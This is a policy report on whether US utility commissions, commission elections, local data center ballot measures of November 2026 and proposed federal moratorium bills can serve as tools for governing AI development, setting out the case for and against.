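Members of the public can speak at a commission's hearings, but a group has more influence if it formally *intervenes* in a rate case. It can then demand documents from the utility, call expert witnesses, question the utility's witnesses, join a settlement and appeal the result. State consumer advocates, factories and environmental groups routinely intervene. *Infrastructure Risk*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, advises campaigners to use rate cases to seek separate rates for large loads, or to petition the commission for them where the utility has not acted. Intervenors have to stick to issues the commission can decide, so it would probably not consider testimony about dangerous AI.

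Campaigners can also apply pressure outside hearings. In Ohio, the group Columbus Stand Up organized opposition to AEP's proposed rate increase. The state approved a temporary decrease instead, although WYSU warned that it could lead to higher rates later. The group's co-founder, Morgan Harper, wants lower bills and more clean energy, and did not say whether she would support a ban on data centers.

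Ten states choose their utility commissioners in partisan elections. Georgia's commission had five Republican members when it approved six rate increases in three years that together added $43 a month to the average household's bill. In November 2025, Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson defeated two of the Republicans with nearly 63% of the vote each, according to Castanet's *Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (2025). Environmental groups spent more than $3 million on the campaign. Turnout was 30% of that in the previous year's presidential election, and Republicans called the result a fluke.

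A year later, Georgia voters re-elected Hubbard and elected another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, giving the party a 3–2 majority on the commission. Pro-industry groups had spent more than $3 million supporting Edwards's opponent, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026). The new majority can examine Georgia Power's data center contracts and its plans for gas plants, but the commission is not due to review the utility's rates and profits again until 2028.

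Edwards also supports a freeze on data center construction proposed by Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Democrats win Georgia utility board seats after data center backlash*. A utility commission does not issue building permits, so the freeze would probably have to come from the legislature, which meets on January 11, 2027.

Nine states elected commissioners in 2026, and Democrats won five of the 15 contested seats, according to Truthdig's *How the Blue Wave Hit Utility Commissions*. Two of those wins were in Arizona, where Republicans had held all five seats. Kevin Thompson, an incumbent who lost there, owned a consulting firm and had acknowledged having a data center client. The four Democrats who won in Georgia and Arizona all promised closer scrutiny of data centers because of costs and uncontrolled growth. Nothing in their campaigns suggests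 that they would use power supply to influence AI companies.

Louisiana shows the limits of this approach. Republicans won both seats there after raising $1.26 million, compared with less than $40,000 for the Democrats. Louisiana is one of six states where utilities can give money directly to candidates for the body that regulates them, and Stephanie Hilferty, one of the winners, accepted such donations. Both outgoing commissioners had supported Meta's huge Hyperion campus. At the companies' request, the commission had agreed to speed up its review and scheduled the final vote for November 18, after the election but before the new members took office, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC election results* (2026).

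In most states, voters influence the commission only through the governor or legislature that appoints it. Texas's governor appoints all five members of the Public Utility Commission, but only as seats open. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott in November, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers. She may not need new commissioners to impose one, since Abbott paused connections by ordering an audit.

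### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

Local opposition had already blocked or delayed data center projects before the midterm elections. The tracker Data Center Watch counted 75 such projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). That was about as many as in all of 2025.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and sided with restrictions in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio had about half of the measures. Other trackers counted as many as 47 measures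 nationwide.

Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that 77% of voters rejected data center development, although the technology industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That spending estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, which opposes the projects.

The measures vary greatly in strength. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, each with more than three quarters of the vote. A Kansas community banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Other measures pause approvals for as little as 180 days, require a public vote on each project, or only advise officials to act. The most common type, especially in the Midwest,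 limits a site's electrical demand, typically to 25 MW, which would rule out the 500 MW campus but allow an ordinary data center.

A local ban can stop a developer that a utility cannot, because a campus with its own gas plant can do without a grid connection but still needs land where the local government allows the building. Projects in West Virginia's microgrid districts are an exception and do not need that local approval.

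The measures generally can't stop data centers that are already running, and they won't apply to many projects under development either. State law often protects *vested rights*, which let a developer with final approvals build under the old rules. In Joliet, nearly 80% of voters supported restrictions, but PowerHouse Hillwood had signed its annexation agreement with the city months earlier. Whether the vote affects its 1.8 GW campus may depend on which approvals count as final under Illinois law.

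The measures also apply only within local boundaries. The United States has about 19,500 cities, towns and villages, and only about 40 places adopted restrictions that day. A developer that loses a vote can look for a site in the next county, possibly served by the same utility and substation. Analysts expected some projects to move to other states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

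Voters' reasons were mixed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question did not separate the two. An October poll of Ohio adults by Ohio Northern University found that 55% opposed data centers in their communities. Keith Durkin, a professor at the university, said the main worries were electricity bills and a vulnerable grid, and that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas shared them.

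### Who links a moratorium to AI safety

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data center construction, explicitly to make AI safer. Their bill, announced on March 25, 2026, would bring about a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez also cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at the time.

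The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban building or upgrading any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. The ban would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The bill cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Projects already under construction would have to stop. Because the ban applies to construction, a developer could not avoid it by generating its own power.

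Congress could end the moratorium only by passing laws that meet several conditions. The federal government would have to review AI products for safety before their release, and the public would have to share in the wealth that AI companies create. New data centers could not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and affected communities would need the power to reject them. The moratorium would continue even if Congress passed a strict AI safety law but could not agree on labor or climate, which makes the bill a weak way to bargain with AI companies over safety.

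Other supporters of a moratorium talk mostly about local harms. At an event hosted by the campaign group Food & Water Watch on November 17, 2026, several House Democrats and members-elect called on Congress to pass the Sanders bill. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were driving up costs, straining the grid and polluting air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch's own case for a moratorium is mainly about how much energy data centers use, an amount it calls "mind-boggling" (Food & Water Watch, 2026).

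Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium on data centers after his party's midterm losses. He has also pressed experts on who is liable when AI agents go out of control, but Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) links his position on data centers mainly to electricity costs. The GRID Act, his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own power source. Households would pay less for the grid, but utilities and grid operators would lose most of their influence over the data centers that left it.

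Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide data center moratorium that would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, pollute, make excessive noise, or involve secret agreements or special deals. These conditions would not restrict which AI models a company could train.

Two recent bills aimed at AI itself do not depend on utilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to a summary from Sanders's office. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require large developers to be able to shut down their own models on orders from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Colgan,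 Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that federal and state officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system under current law.

### The case for using power and construction to govern AI

The physical argument is that the largest AI sites are few, easy to spot and slow to build. Epoch AI can estimate their size from satellite images and public permits. A government can inspect a building or stop construction more easily than it can track software that people can copy in minutes. A large campus usually takes a year or more to build, so officials have time to act before it starts training models.

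Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue that Congress needs such a delay because AI is developing faster than lawmakers can respond. Voters may also be more willing to restrict data centers than any other part of AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in an early December speech, Sanders called the ballot results an "unmistakable message" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In a Politico poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The two groups probably overlap, but opposing a data center nearby is different from supporting a national pause on AI.

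AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that only the federal government can solve the problem of relocation, because a developer that meets resistance can move to a nearby district with weaker protections. It cites a project that moved across the state line from Memphis. Customers across a utility's territory can also pay for a data center that one town approves. The same logic applies to AI safety, since a model trained in Mississippi is available to users in Tennessee.

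### The case against

Many critics agree that AI needs more control but think blocking data center construction is the wrong way to get it. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls blocking construction a "tempting shortcut" that would not create democratic oversight of AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slower construction will not end the demand for computing power, and recommends more transparency and binding agreements with communities.

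Some people oppose a moratorium on national security grounds, fearing that it would help China. Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China, WSOC-TV reported. To address this concern, the Sanders bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it harder for those countries to buy American equipment, but it would not stop a country from using chips it makes itself.

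People worried about catastrophic AI risks also disagree about moratoria. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that even a full year without construction might delay the most advanced AI by only months. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would use the time to improve their methods and prepare power supplies for when building resumed. The post instead favors a treaty banning superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centers to verify compliance. That plan still relies on large sites being easy to see, but not on utilities refusing to connect them.

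The post's estimate of a few months may be too low for the bill that Sanders later introduced, which prohibits upgrades to existing sites as well as new construction. SemiAnalysis forecasts a record build-out, so a strict one-year freeze would hold back a large share of the computing power that AI companies plan to use. A commenter on the post warned that companies could keep improving their software during the pause, then make a sudden jump in capability when they got more computing power.

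The political objection is harder to answer. Opponents could portray AI safety as a cover for left-wing environmental politics, which would make later rules on computing power harder to pass. Hawley's support weakens this objection somewhat, since it shows that a moratorium can attract Republicans. But he joined after an election in which data centers had become unpopular, and he might lose interest if electricity bills fell.

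Delay could also strengthen the richest companies. National Law Review noted that local restrictions make finished data centers and approved sites more valuable, and that their owners may be able to charge higher rents. In the comments on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a forum discussion about learning from "not in my backyard" campaigns, one reader argued that AI companies would pay more. Electricity is a small enough part of a campus's cost that Amazon or Google could absorb a much higher price. A smaller AI developer would have to rent from companies that already had power, and some of those landlords would also be its competitors.

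Officials may also be unable to control where the industry goes. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), published on the free-market blog Truth on the Market, compares governors and regulators to Adam Smith's "man of system", who thinks he can move people like chess pieces. It argues that they cannot dictate the location, power source and labor terms of data centers while also keeping rates low and preserving the American lead in AI. The relocation of data centers from Singapore to Johor supports this view. The argument is weaker against a national ban, because developers would have only foreign sites left, and American export controls could limit the supply of chips there.
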